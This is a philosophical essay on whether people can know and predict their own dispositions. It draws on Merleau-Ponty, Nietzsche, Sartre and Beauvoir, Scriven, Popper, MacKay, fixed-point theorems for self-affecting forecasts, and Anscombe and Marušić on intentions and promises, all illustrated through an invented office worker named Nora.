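Sometimes the pattern becomes clear only gradually. Rousse describes someone who feels strongly drawn to another person and asks himself whether he is in love, afraid of being alone, or charmed by a likeness to someone he used to know. He tests each description against everything he has felt and done, including what seemed unimportant, and keeps the one that makes best sense of it all. Nora could test "cautious", "frightened" and "not very interested" against her silences in the same way.

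The description he keeps may be wrong. Merleau-Ponty contrasts Marcel with a man who says he is in love, arranges his life round a woman for a while, and then finds that he wasn't in love. In Rousse's version, the man is about to meet her parents when the visit suddenly seems dreadful. Looking back, he finds something other than love, such as boredom, habit, shared convictions, or her resemblance to another woman. Merleau-Ponty says that only part of him was involved, such as the traveller, the widower or "the man at 40".

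This man was not pretending. Merleau-Ponty reserves the charge of bad faith for someone who talks of love without ever believing that his life was engaged in it. Rousse compares the first man to a walker who sees a patch of sunlight on the path ahead as a flat stone and is already preparing to step on it. Once the walker sees the sunlight, it seems to him that it was obviously sunlight all along.

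The comparison makes the man's second opinion seem more reliable than it is. Nothing on the path changed between the two looks, so the walker can be sure his first look was mistaken. But the man himself may have changed. Someone who leaves his wife after ten years may say he never really loved her, which is convenient for him to believe. Habit and shared convictions don't prove that his love was an illusion, because most lasting marriages are full of both. He would do better to decide between his two accounts by looking at what he wrote to her at the time, or what he did when she was ill.

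Merleau-Ponty can accept this, since he thinks every interpretation of oneself is provisional, including one that corrects an earlier mistake. His view is therefore consistent, but it doesn't help the man decide which interpretation to believe.

The man's self-report, "I love her", was partly right. It described how he was inclined to act that month, and his listeners were mistaken only if they took it as a forecast for the next ten years. A friend who had seen him fall in love on three earlier holidays would have made a better forecast.

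### Was it love before he called it love?

Philosophers disagree about whether Marcel discovers his love or partly makes it by recognising it. According to Rousse, Cassam holds that the love in Proust's episode was already a fact, and that Marcel discovered it by observing himself with the help of some theory of what love is. Rousse thinks Merleau-Ponty would reject this, and supports Merleau-Ponty's view with the philosopher Charles Taylor's argument that putting an unclear feeling into words changes the feeling.

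Rousse's case rests on the idea that Marcel's feelings were indefinite before he named them. Rousse compares them to another of Merleau-Ponty's examples, a harbour where the boats' masts at first blend into the trees behind them and then suddenly separate. He also says that the impatience and the boredom became evidence of love only once Marcel saw them as love. And when Marcel calls his feelings love rather than fascination, he gives the relationship a direction it didn't have before.

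The claim about evidence seems wrong as it stands. A fingerprint is evidence before the detective finds it. Marcel's impatience was also evidence before he saw what it was evidence of, though he could use it only afterward.

Suppose that Albertine had moved to another city a week before he realised. If he would have been miserable, lost interest in his work and looked up the trains, then he already had the dispositions to react that way, whether or not he had a word for them. The illusory case supports Cassam too. If calling it love were enough to make it love, the second man could not have been mistaken. Rousse allows that some descriptions fit better than others, but then there must be something for them to fit.

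Taylor is more convincing about what happens next, and Nietzsche had already said that our opinion of ourselves helps to form our character. Once Marcel has told himself that he loves Albertine, he may turn down a job abroad, make her a promise, or forgive her something he would not have forgiven a week earlier. These new dispositions come partly from his naming the old ones, although his statement is still mainly a discovery of dispositions he had had for months.

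### The worker, and whether we can change at will

The other main case is political. In Rousse's account, a factory worker has always taken low pay and a lack of control over his work as how life is. He hears that men in another trade have won a rise by striking. Then wages go up in his own factory, but prices rise too and he still can't make ends meet. Nor can the day labourers and small farmers nearby. These had seemed separate misfortunes, but he gradually comes to see one group of people in the same position, with himself among them. Eventually he says that he is a worker and means more by it than his job.

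Interpretation seems to matter more in this case than in Marcel's. The man's wages and his neighbours' debts are facts whatever he thinks of them. But another man with the same wages might have come to see himself mainly as a father with a family to feed, or as a member of his parish, and made reasonable sense of his life that way. Rousse adds that someone in this position may hesitate because he doesn't yet know how the new commitment would fit with family and tradition. The facts make some descriptions of the man false, but there may still be more than one that he could grow into.

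Merleau-Ponty meant the case as an objection to Jean-Paul Sartre. Sartre held that a man becomes class-conscious by freely choosing to see society as a struggle between classes. Merleau-Ponty replied that the man had lived as a worker long before he judged that he was one, and that his earlier life made the judgement attractive without forcing it on him.

Webber (2023), in *Rethinking Existentialism*, explains the theory behind Sartre's answer, which Sartre called radical freedom. A person's behaviour comes from his projects, the aims and values he has taken up. One walker sees a "keep off the grass" sign as a reason to go round because he wants to avoid a fuss, while another sees it as a reason to walk straight across because he enjoys disobeying. Merleau-Ponty could agree with this much. But Sartre adds that projects have no inertia. They last only as long as we keep endorsing them, and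 we can drop any of them by really meaning to.

If Sartre is right, there is not much for Nora to find out about how she will behave on Thursday. She has been choosing silence for fifteen years, and she can choose otherwise. Sartre does allow that changing one project may upset many others, and that people hide some of their projects from themselves. For example, someone might be set on proving himself inferior and need an analyst's help to see it.

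Simone de Beauvoir, who worked closely with Sartre, thought that projects harden the longer we pursue them. Webber illustrates this with Chantal, a teacher in one of Beauvoir's early stories. Chantal has rejected her strict Catholic upbringing and wants to treat her students as equals and help them live freely. But she is annoyed when a student treats her as an equal. When another badly needs her help with something that offends the values she grew up with, she finds the request disgusting.

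Chantal sincerely prefers her new values, but she has not acted on them for long, and the old ones still affect how she sees her students. On Beauvoir's view, she can gradually get rid of the old values by repeatedly acting against them. Her annoyance could have warned her that she had not finished doing so, if she had taken it as evidence about herself rather than about the student's manners.

Webber thinks Beauvoir's theory is better because it explains what it is to be committed to something. Sartre gives the example of a gambler who sincerely resolves to stop, then places a bet at the next opportunity. The gambler was not committed to stopping in the way he is committed to staying alive, but Sartre can't explain the difference. Beauvoir can say that the man has acted on the aim of staying alive all his life, but has only recently begun to act on the aim of stopping. Some people give up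 cigarettes overnight and never go back, so hardening can't fully explain commitment, but few rules for judging resolutions work better. According to Webber, Sartre himself had adopted Beauvoir's view by the end of the 1940s.

Webber also warns against merging Beauvoir's theory with Merleau-Ponty's. Beauvoir doesn't use the word "sedimentation". In her theory, the values a person has pursued harden, while Merleau-Ponty is concerned with a background of unspoken knowledge. The two often occur together. Nora's long experience of managers is mostly unspoken knowledge, and she might keep hearing danger in a raised voice for years after she had stopped caring about promotion.

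In a note from 1960, Merleau-Ponty says even a firm decision is ambiguous in this way. A man who breaks with the Communist Party remains a sort of Communist outside it. If he says he has left Communism behind, he is no longer a member, but he may be wrong about how he will react to the next strike.

### The blind spot

In other notes from the same year, Merleau-Ponty returns to the problem of seeing what one sees with. The retina has a spot that registers nothing, because the nerve fibres carrying signals from the rest of the eye leave through it. He says that consciousness has a similar blind spot. "What it does not see is what makes it see", he writes, and he adds that this is so in principle. The things it misses, he says, include its own embodiment and the structures through which a world appears to it.

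These are private notes, often in half-sentences, so it would be rash to treat them as a finished theory. The items on his list are also too general to show that a man can't see his own jealousy. That would follow only if jealousy were one of the things he looks with. It may well be while he feels jealous, and then his wife seems oddly cheerful about her new colleague, and he doesn't see that he is jealous.

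The comparison with the eye is more encouraging than Merleau-Ponty makes it sound. Anyone can locate his blind spot by closing one eye and moving a dot across a page until it vanishes. He never sees the spot, but he learns where it is from where the dot disappears. The jealous man could get some indirect self-knowledge in a similar way, by asking three friends whether his wife seems cheerful to them.

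A blind spot also differs from the unconscious as people usually picture it, following Freud, where the mind contains thoughts that would be conscious if something were not keeping them out. Merleau-Ponty says we should look for the unconscious "in front of us", in the way our surroundings are arranged for us. He denies that it is a thought we merely happen to be unable to reach. On his account, Marcel's love for Albertine was in plain view, in the dullness of every day on which he didn't see her. The usual picture would make it a thought Marcel already had, which something kept from becoming conscious.

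He applies this to one of Freud's cases. A patient remembered a butterfly with yellow stripes. Analysis connected it with a kind of yellow-streaked pear, and the Russian word for the pear, Grusha, was also the name of a young maid. Merleau-Ponty thinks such explanations sound incredible because we imagine someone inside the patient who knew all this and made up the puzzle. He suggests that the butterfly, the pear and the maid had come to belong to one pattern in how things struck the patient, without anyone having worked out the connection.

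This view avoids the awkward idea of an inner censor who must know a thought in order to hide it. But it makes it harder to explain why some people get angry when a friend puts the evidence together for them, whereas Marcel only failed to put it together himself. The earlier account of the man still stuck in an old love affair helps a little, since he has a reason not to see that it is over. But someone who fights off a conclusion seems to have some idea of what it is, and Freud's picture allows for that more easily.

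### How close is this to Nietzsche?

Chouraqui (2009), in *A Study in Ambiguity*, argues that the two philosophers both reject the traditional idea of truth as objectivity, and then ask what in our ordinary lives made us believe in it. In Chouraqui's reading, they answer that simply by living we treat things as true before we have made any claim about them. They also come to think that reality falsifies itself, because what is indefinite appears as definite.

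Chouraqui is writing about truth in general, but the same pattern appears in what Nietzsche and Merleau-Ponty say about self-knowledge. One man in Nietzsche's street hears the laughter as an insult from the start, and Nora sees her papers as needing to be read as soon as she looks down at them. In both cases, the person's own tendency appears to them as a fact about the world. It is a separate question whether this means some of our dispositions must stay hidden however long we look.

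Nietzsche and Merleau-Ponty disagree about how words affect us. Nietzsche thought that when we become conscious of something in ourselves, we reduce it to what we have in common with everyone else, and so falsify it. Merleau-Ponty thought that a thought is often incomplete until we express it. The worker in his example learns something true about himself by finding out what he has in common with other people.

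Chouraqui sees a similar contrast in their politics. Merleau-Ponty hoped that people of all countries would recognise and join one another. Nietzsche despised the comfortable, sociable creature he called the last human, and Chouraqui remarks that Merleau-Ponty seems to long for exactly that creature. Chouraqui doesn't think this rules out comparing the two, since both wrote about much besides politics.

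Merleau-Ponty and Nietzsche would also expect different things of Nora once she notices that her silences don't fit her opinion of herself. For Merleau-Ponty, such a misfit is uncomfortable, and the discomfort draws a person towards a description that makes better sense of what she does. Nietzsche would expect one of her drives to supply a description that flatters her. "I was tired" removes the discomfort just as well as "I was frightened" does, and it is easier for her to admit. Neither philosopher collected evidence of how often people settle for the easier explanation.

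## Could any agent know all of its own dispositions?

Nietzsche wrote about drives and Merleau-Ponty about bodies and habits, but they share an argument:

1. An agent notices and judges things from a perspective.
2. Some of its dispositions shape that perspective, by affecting what it notices and what seems worth doing.
3. While a disposition does this, the agent experiences the result as a feature of the world, such as an insolent cashier or papers that need reading, and not as a tendency of its own.
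4. When the agent turns to examine itself, it does so from a perspective too, which other dispositions have shaped.
5. So at any moment, some of the agent's dispositions shape its view without being in view.

If this is right, nobody can survey their whole character at once. But it doesn't follow that any particular disposition must stay hidden permanently, because different dispositions could be hidden at different times, just as a shop can be staffed at every hour by different people.

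Premise 3 also has exceptions, such as McGinn's impatience, which he recognises as his own while he feels it.

Even when an agent can't observe a disposition directly, it can still learn about it indirectly, just as a man can learn from a mirror that his eye is bloodshot and needs drops.

### When the same trait reads the evidence

In a stronger version of the argument, the traits an agent wants to learn about may also affect how it reads the indirect evidence. Suppose the aggressive customer's wife tells him that he picks quarrels, and he takes this as another provocation. A vain man has the same problem if he chooses friends who admire him and then asks them what he is like.

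Whether this stops the agent from learning about the trait depends on how badly the trait distorts the evidence. Suppose Nora starts by thinking she is as likely to be timid as not, and each silence in front of a bully ought to double the odds that she is timid. Because she likes to think of herself as brave, she lets each silence raise the odds by only a fifth. After four silences the odds have roughly doubled, since 1.2 to the fourth power is about 2.07. She is still learning, but she needs four meetings to learn what a fair judge would learn from one.

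If she completely explained away every silence, the odds would never change. The customer is worse off, because every quarrel shifts his odds in the wrong direction.

An outside check can help even him, as long as his temper plays no part in producing the result. A colour-blind man can't discover his condition by looking harder at colours. But an optician can show him a page of coloured dots and ask what number he sees, and he will miss a number that most people read easily. His eyes are as faulty during the test as before it, but the test still works because the optician compares his answer with other people's instead of asking him to judge his own eyes.

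Nora could arrange a similar check for Thursday's meeting. She writes down beforehand what will count as speaking up, such as saying one sentence of disagreement to the manager while the trainee is still in the room. A colleague then records whether she did it, and Nora can't change the record by saying she was tired. The check works badly if Nora decides what counts after the meeting, or if the colleague is also frightened of the manager, because the two of them may then agree that no sensible person would have spoken.

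Nora may also learn nothing from the check, even if her colleague learns something about her, if she decides that the meeting was untypical. To learn from it, she needs another disposition strong enough to make her accept an unwelcome result. For instance, if she always pays her debts, she could bet her colleague twenty pounds that she will speak.

Outside checks can therefore correct an agent about particular traits, but they aren't guaranteed to correct it about all of them. An agent with no vanity or fear would avoid most of these troubles. But several twentieth-century philosophers tried to prove that even an ideally honest and well-informed agent couldn't predict everything it would do.

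### The agent that does the opposite

The simplest proof uses an agent that sets out to defy predictions. Suppose Nora's friend must write "speak" or "quiet" on a card, which Nora will read before the meeting. She has resolved to do the opposite of whatever he writes.

1. If he writes "speak", she keeps quiet.
2. If he writes "quiet", she speaks.
3. He has to write one or the other.
4. So whatever he writes is wrong.

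Learning more about Nora doesn't help him, because even if he knew the state of every nerve in her body, he would still have only two words to choose from. The proof doesn't depend on free will either, since he would fail in the same way with a one-line program that prints 0 when it receives 1, and 1 when it receives 0.

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called such agents contrapredictive and argued that they don't need the card. If Nora knows everything her friend knows about her and has time to reason it through, she can work out his prediction and defy it. Scriven concluded that the friend's information either implies nothing about her choice or implies something false.

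This goes too far, because the facts may settle what Nora will do even when the friend has no way of telling her correctly. Suppose everyone knows that he writes "quiet" whenever he is stuck. Then everyone, including him, knows that Nora will speak. He can tell his wife this or put it in a sealed envelope, but he can't put it on the card.

Scriven accepts that an onlooker could predict the whole affair, unless Nora also wants to defy the onlooker and knows what the onlooker knows. He adds that if she has n options, she can defy at most n − 1 forecasters. With two options, she can't prove both her friend and the onlooker wrong if they predict different choices.

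Scriven points out that the friend can be more confident in his prediction if he makes it less specific. For example, if Nora is choosing from ten dishes and the waiter predicts the soup, an onlooker can safely predict that she will order something else, but that still leaves nine dishes she might choose.

When Nora makes the prediction herself, an envelope can't keep her from knowing it. So an agent that always acts against its own predictions can't correctly predict what it will do. Few people behave this way for long, but someone who thinks "I'll probably have a third drink" and then goes home after two has done so once. An agent that always did whatever it predicted would never be wrong.

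Even a contrarian like Nora can know her own disposition, which is simply to do the opposite of what she reads. The proof shows only that nobody can hand her a card that correctly predicts what she will do.

### Popper's machine

In his two-part 1950 paper *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a predictor cannot fully predict its own future. He wanted to show that this holds even in a world that obeys strict physical laws, if the predictor is part of that world.

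One of his reasons is that a machine can't keep a full account of its own activity, because keeping the account is part of the activity. A diarist who wants to record everything he does has to record that he is writing the diary, and then that he has recorded this.

An agent trying to know all of its own dispositions is more likely to run out of time than room. Programmers have written short programs that print their own complete text, so a machine can contain a full description of its own design. But if a machine tries to find out what it will be doing at five o'clock by going through every step in advance, it can't get the answer any sooner than by waiting. It can take a short cut, as Nora does when she predicts that she will be asleep at three in the morning, but a short cut leaves out most of the detail.

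Popper also used Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions unanswered, including whether those axioms are consistent. Popper argued that a predicting machine faces such a question about its own stock of information, so it can't predict whether it will be able to answer that question later.

But its designer could have it print "error" whenever anyone asks a question of this kind. The machine could then predict exactly what it will do when someone asks, although it still couldn't answer the question. Popper's argument shows that there is some mathematics the machine can't do, but it doesn't show that there is some behaviour the machine can't predict.

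Izolda Takács, who traces the argument back to Popper and Gödel, holds that it is objectively impossible for an agent to predict itself, and that determinism therefore contradicts itself. Both claims seem too strong. An agent that always does what it predicts can predict itself. Determinism requires only that the future follow from the present, not that anyone in the world be able to predict it.

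### MacKay's brain scientist

Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, was more interested in choice. In MacKay (1960), *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk that summarises an argument he published in the journal *Mind* the same year, he supposes that the brain is a machine and that a super-scientist can read it and calculate what its owner is about to decide. Does the scientist then know the truth about the decision before its owner has made it? MacKay argued that he doesn't, in the following way:

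1. The scientist writes down the state of your brain, including the part that will change when you take in what he has written.
2. If you read the account and believe it, that part of your brain changes.
3. The account then no longer fits you, so you would be wrong to believe it.
4. A truth is something that anyone would be right to believe.
5. So the account, however accurate while the scientist keeps it to himself, is not the truth about you.

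MacKay concluded that the decision remains open for the person making it, whatever the scientist has calculated. Ten years later, in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he contrasted this with astronomy. Anyone who accepts an astronomer's data and theory is logically committed to accepting the astronomer's dates for future eclipses. MacKay called this "unconditional assent" and thought that you could not be logically required to give it to a forecast of your own choice.

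MacKay allowed an exception for breathing. Reading about your breathing may speed it up, but a scientist can work out by how much and write down a figure that will be right once you have read it. MacKay thought this was impossible for belief, because your brain would already have to be in the state that reading the account would produce.

That isn't a good reason, because the scientist can describe your brain as it will be after you have read the account, just as he did with your breathing. If he writes "once you have read this, you will believe that I have been studying your brain", you will probably believe it, and it will be true.

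The philosopher William Hasker put a case of this sort to MacKay in 1978. The scientist correctly predicts both what you will do and that you will believe the prediction. MacKay replied that you were never unconditionally bound to believe the prediction, because it would have been false if you had disbelieved it. Hasker answered that, by that standard, no one could ever be unconditionally bound to believe any prediction.

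Hasker's argument is stronger on the question of self-knowledge. Whether Nora could have refused to believe a forecast may matter to her freedom, but to know what she will do, she needs only a forecast that stays true once she believes it. Two economists and a political scientist had already studied when such forecasts exist.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Farmers who hear that wheat will be expensive next year may plant more of it, which lowers the price and makes the forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether anyone could publish a correct forecast when people react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about voters who read election polls. According to *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), a critique of Simon, the dispute was partly about whether social science differs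 in kind from physics. Some philosophers thought it must, because people, unlike planets, react to forecasts.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the answer that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani gave to whether a public forecast can be correct when it affects the outcome. Let R(P) be the price that results when a forecaster announces the price P. A correct forecast is then a price for which R(P) = P, called a fixed point. All three used Brouwer's theorem to show that at least one fixed point exists if the values stay within fixed limits and R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

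For a single probability, the true chance can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So if the true chance never jumps as the forecast rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point.

Suppose Nora's friend tells her the chance, p, that she will keep quiet on Thursday. A higher figure stings more and makes her more likely to speak. Her chance of keeping quiet after hearing p is 0.8 − 0.5p. The forecast is correct when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p ≈ 0.533, so her friend will be right if he tells her 53.3 per cent.

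Suppose instead that Nora ignores any forecast below 0.5, leaving her chance of silence at 0.8, but that any forecast of 0.5 or more provokes her and cuts the chance to 0.3. No forecast is correct, because those below 0.5 are too low and the rest are too high.

| Forecast Nora hears | Chance of silence, smooth response | Chance of silence, response that jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
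| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In the smooth case, the friend could also find his figure by repeated correction, trying each resulting chance as his next figure. Saying 0.8 would make the chance 0.4, and saying 0.4 would make it 0.6. The next figures are 0.5 and 0.55, and the series approaches 0.533. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on such a series converging. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had misunderstood the theorem.

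They were right, as a simpler case shows. Suppose that when he tells Nora her chance of staying silent is p, her actual chance becomes 1 − p. If he starts with 0.8 and keeps correcting his forecast, it will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, but a forecast of 0.5 would be correct and need no correction.

The same response reveals a gap in Scriven's argument. He held that a contrarian could defy forecasts about percentages as easily as any others, by doing a thing (100 − r) per cent of the time when the forecast is r per cent. But a forecast of 50 per cent would then come true. To defy it, she would have to answer 50 with some other figure, such as 80, and her response would then jump at 50.

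The cosmologist John Barrow objected in his newspaper letter *In short* (1998) that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete things like choices. He is right about the card, which has no option between "speak" and "quiet". The theorem applies to Nora only because the friend forecasts a chance, which comes in degrees.

Chances may also jump less often than single decisions do. If the figure that provokes Nora depends on how well she slept, which her friend doesn't know, her response averaged over good and bad nights may be smooth. In that case, there is again a forecast he could give that would be correct.

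### Finding the right forecast

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but forecasters may never find it. Palacio-Vera points out that they would have to know how people would respond to any forecast, including how far they would believe it. If Nora takes her friend only half seriously, her chance of silence might be 0.8 − 0.25p, where p is the chance he tells her, and the correct forecast would be 0.64. If he told her 0.533, the true chance would be about 0.667.

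One advantage of Nora making the forecast herself is that she doesn't have to guess how far she will believe it. But to learn how she responds to different forecasts, she would need to believe each of them in turn, and she can't make herself believe 0.2 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to whole economies whose future is uncertain. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

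A forecaster who finds the correct figure may still have a reason not to give it. An online essay, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, considers forecasters rewarded for accuracy. Suppose confidence helps Nora speak up, so that if she puts her chance of speaking up at p, the true chance is 0.1 + 0.8p. The only correct forecast is 0.5. Suppose also that her penalty is the square of the gap between her forecast and the result, which is 1 if she speaks and 0 if she stays silent. This is a standard way to reward honest forecasts when they don't affect the outcome.

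If she says 0.5, she pays 0.25 whatever happens. If she says she is certain to speak, the true chance rises to 0.9, and she pays 1 only one time in ten, so her average penalty is 0.1. She scores better by being overconfident, although her forecast is then wrong by a tenth. A reader's comment on the essay suggests that this may be why people are so often overconfident. (Developers who train a language model to describe its own behaviour face a related difficulty, since the training may change that behaviour.)

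### What an agent could still know

Complete self-prediction looks impossible for any agent that is part of the world. A disposition covers situations that may never arise, and no agent has time to work through them all. Some agents cannot predict even some individual acts of their own with certainty, as the card example shows.

But many dispositions hardly change when the agent learns about them. An astronomer ignores his computer's gravitational pull on Jupiter because it is far too small to affect his forecast. Similarly, if Nora learns that she is left-handed, she may buy different scissors, but she will still reach for things with her left hand.

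The size of the problem depends on how strongly the agent responds to its own forecast. Suppose that Nora's chance of silence were 0.8 − 0.05p, so that hearing a forecast p hardly affected her. If her friend ignored this effect and said 0.8, the true chance would be 0.76, which is close enough for almost any purpose. Even when her response jumps, he can tell her truthfully that the chance will be either 0.3 or 0.8. And if she knows where the jump is, she knows that being told she will probably keep quiet makes her speak, which is an important fact about herself.

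People's mistakes about themselves can be much larger than any these proofs require. Nora overrated her boldness in all five of her invented situations. She could have found this error by keeping count, and it didn't come from defying her own forecast or from the limits Gödel's theorem describes.

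## When an agent says what it will do, is it predicting or deciding?

Nora's friend can only estimate what she will do on Thursday, but Nora can also decide. If the trainee asks Nora whether she will speak up, Nora might remember her past silences and answer "probably not". Or she might think about how the manager treats people, decide that somebody has to object, and answer "yes". Both answers are self-predictions, but only the first is a conclusion from evidence about Nora.

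### Reasons for expecting and reasons for acting

In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished predictions from expressions of intention by the reasons a speaker could give for them. Suppose Nora says that she is going to blush and that she is going to object. Her reason for saying she will blush might be that she always does when people look at her, which makes it likely. Her reason for saying she will object might be that the trainee has done nothing wrong. This second reason concerns "what it would be good to make happen" (Anscombe's phrase, quoted by Marušić and Schwenkler in *Agency and Evidence*) and isn't evidence that she will object.

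Anscombe thought it useless to look for an inner feeling that distinguishes an intention. The wording doesn't help much either, since "I'm going to keep quiet" could express a decision or a pessimistic prediction.

The difference matters when the statement turns out false. Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. If both lists include "butter" but the man buys margarine, the detective has to correct his list, whereas the man's list is fine and he has bought the wrong thing. When Nora decides to speak and then keeps quiet, her statement is like the man's list. She has failed to do what she decided to do, but she need not have lied, been ignorant of her own character or changed her mind.

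A person can even intend one thing and expect the opposite. Anscombe's example is a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, yet is determined not to. Nora could likewise intend to object and expect to fail.

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran bases his account of self-knowledge on a similar contrast. Someone who asks himself what he thinks or feels may want to discover a fact about himself, but often he wants to settle the question. If he asks himself whether he believes it will rain, he normally looks at the sky and not at his own mind. In the same way, Nora can answer "what will you do?" by thinking about what to do. Moran holds that her answer then has an authority that no observer's answer has, because she is the person who has to decide and not because she has a better view of her own mind.

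Moran imagines someone who tosses a coin to settle a question and then tosses it again to make sure. The second toss can't confirm the first, and only shows that he never let the first settle the question. Nora does something similar if she decides to speak and then examines her decision for signs of whether it will last. But Moran doesn't think she should ignore her record. He says Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to stop, has to face both his history and his freedom, and deceives himself if he uses either as an excuse to forget the other.

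### What Nora can't decide

On Monday, Nora hasn't yet thought about the meeting. Her friend may know everything about her past, but he can't find out what she has decided because she hasn't decided anything. She can settle the question by making up her mind, and he has to wait until she does. She also knows what would make her reconsider, such as the trainee asking her to stay out of it.

Her friend can't make the decision for her, but once she has told him what she decided and why, he may predict what she will do on Thursday better than she can, if he takes her record more seriously. She therefore doesn't have privileged access in the strict sense.

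She also can't decide everything about how she will react. She can decide to say "that's unfair", because saying it is an act, but she can't decide to be unafraid when the manager turns to look at her. She can decide to keep her temper and still lose it if he insults her too.

Failing to notice the moment to act may be a bigger problem than fear. Suppose she has decided to speak if the manager humiliates the trainee, and he does it with a joke that makes everyone laugh while she is looking at her papers. She realises what happened ten minutes later. She stayed silent without abandoning her decision, because she didn't recognise that it was time to speak. If Nietzsche and Merleau-Ponty were right about how drives and habits affect what we perceive, this will happen often.

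She can take precautions, such as writing her sentence at the top of her papers or asking a colleague to nudge her. These are acts too, so she can decide on them.

Many questions about dispositions can't be answered by making a decision. If someone asks Nora how she would have behaved as a clerk under a dictatorship, "I'd have refused to sign" may feel like a resolution, but she will never have to carry it out. She can only estimate what she would have done, and she has much less evidence about that than about what she will do on Thursday.

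### Can she give odds on her own choice?

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that a person who is deciding what to do can't coherently assign any probability to her own options. Rabinowicz (2002) sets out and criticises their argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*. Their argument starts from the common assumption that the odds at which a person would bet on an event show how probable she thinks it is.

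For most events, the highest price someone would pay for a bet is a good enough measure of how likely they think the event is. If a ticket pays £100 when it rains, and Nora would pay at most £70 for it, she apparently thinks rain is 70 per cent likely. Now suppose a colleague offers her a ticket that pays £100 if she speaks up on Thursday. She would prefer to keep quiet, but she would put up with a row for anything over £30. If she buys the ticket and speaks up, she receives £100, and £30 of that makes up for the row. So she should be willing to pay up to £70 for the ticket.

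That doesn't mean she thinks she is 70 per cent likely to speak, because without the ticket she would keep quiet. The figure also depends on the size of the prize. For a £1,000 ticket she should pay up to £970, which would suggest a probability of 97 per cent. For a £20 ticket she should pay nothing, because £20 isn't worth a row.

Levi and Spohn also argued that such a probability wouldn't help her choose. She chooses by comparing how good it would be to speak with how good it would be to keep quiet, and how likely she is to do either isn't part of that comparison.

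The betting argument seems to show only that bets are a bad way to measure this probability, because the bet changes what Nora will do. A thermometer so hot that it boils the water can't tell us the water's original temperature, but the water still had one. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the betting argument along with several others, and suggests that probabilities for one's own options have many uses. For example, if Nora might lose her job for objecting on Thursday, she should consider how likely she is to object before she signs the lease on a larger flat today.

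Levi replied to Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) and kept to his view. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek refuted some bad arguments but missed a real puzzle about how a person making a decision should treat evidence of what she is likely to do. This puzzle doesn't depend on bets, and Nora will face it if somebody asks her for a promise.

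### Promising what you will probably not do

Suppose the trainee plans to complain about the manager on Thursday and asks Nora to promise to back her up. Nora has spoken up in front of this manager three times in ten. It seems that she must believe she will do it to promise sincerely, but judging by that record, she probably won't. Berislav Marušić wrote *Evidence and Agency* (2015) about this problem.

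One answer is that Nora should defer to the evidence, believe that her chance is about 30 per cent, and either refuse to promise or promise only to try. *Promising to Try* (2015), a reply to Marušić, sets out his objection to promising only to try. If such a promise commits Nora to overcoming her fear, she is again promising something she will probably not do. If it doesn't, she has promised the trainee too little.

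Marušić himself thinks she may rely on her resolve, because whether she speaks is up to her. In *evidence agency and bad faith*, an interview with the magazine 3:AM, he distinguishes this from promising to do something impossible, which isn't up to anyone.

Marušić and John Schwenkler explain the idea with a marathon that assigns its limited places by lottery. You have an 80 per cent chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80 per cent chance of running, so a bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But you can sensibly decide to run if you get a place, while it makes no sense to decide to run if you run. If you decide to run unless you feel like staying in bed that morning, you haven't decided to run. You can decide to run unless you injure your ankle, because an injury would give you a reason not to run, and simply wanting to stay in bed wouldn't.

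According to Marušić and Schwenkler, someone who bases a belief about her own future action on the odds treats the action as a fact to discover, when it is up to her. They still think she should take the difficulty of following through into account. If she plans to run a race, she should join a training group, avoid playing basketball in the weeks before it, and perhaps watch *Chariots of Fire* to stay enthusiastic. They also admit that she may not *know* that she will run, even if she has reasoned perfectly. They compare this to doing a long calculation correctly and then learning that people like you often make mistakes in such calculations, so that you can no longer claim to know the answer even though you got it right.

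They are right that "I'll probably lose my nerve" is no reason for Nora to keep quiet. But it's hard to see how she can plan without estimating her chances. In one version of the marathon example, the runner joins a training group but decides that a personal trainer isn't worth the money, because hiring one wouldn't improve the odds enough. The runner has to estimate those odds to make that decision. Similarly, a gambler considering paying for a residential clinic needs to know how likely he is to fail without it.

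The trainee needs the estimate even more. Suppose complaining is worth 10 to her with Nora's support and −10 without it, and saying nothing is worth 0. With a 30 per cent chance of support, complaining is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average. If Nora promises support and the trainee believes her, Nora may do the trainee real harm. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which Professor Procrastinate must decide whether to agree to review a book. The best outcome is that he agrees and writes the review, but agreeing and never writing it would be worse than refusing.

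Nora could tell the trainee, "I've decided to back you up, but I've kept quiet seven times out of ten." Marušić and Schwenkler would object, since they find it incoherent to say "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't". Anscombe's example of a man facing torture suggests that such statements can be coherent. Nora would be stating an intention and then an estimate, and the trainee needs to hear both before she decides whether to complain.

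### How far intentions carry

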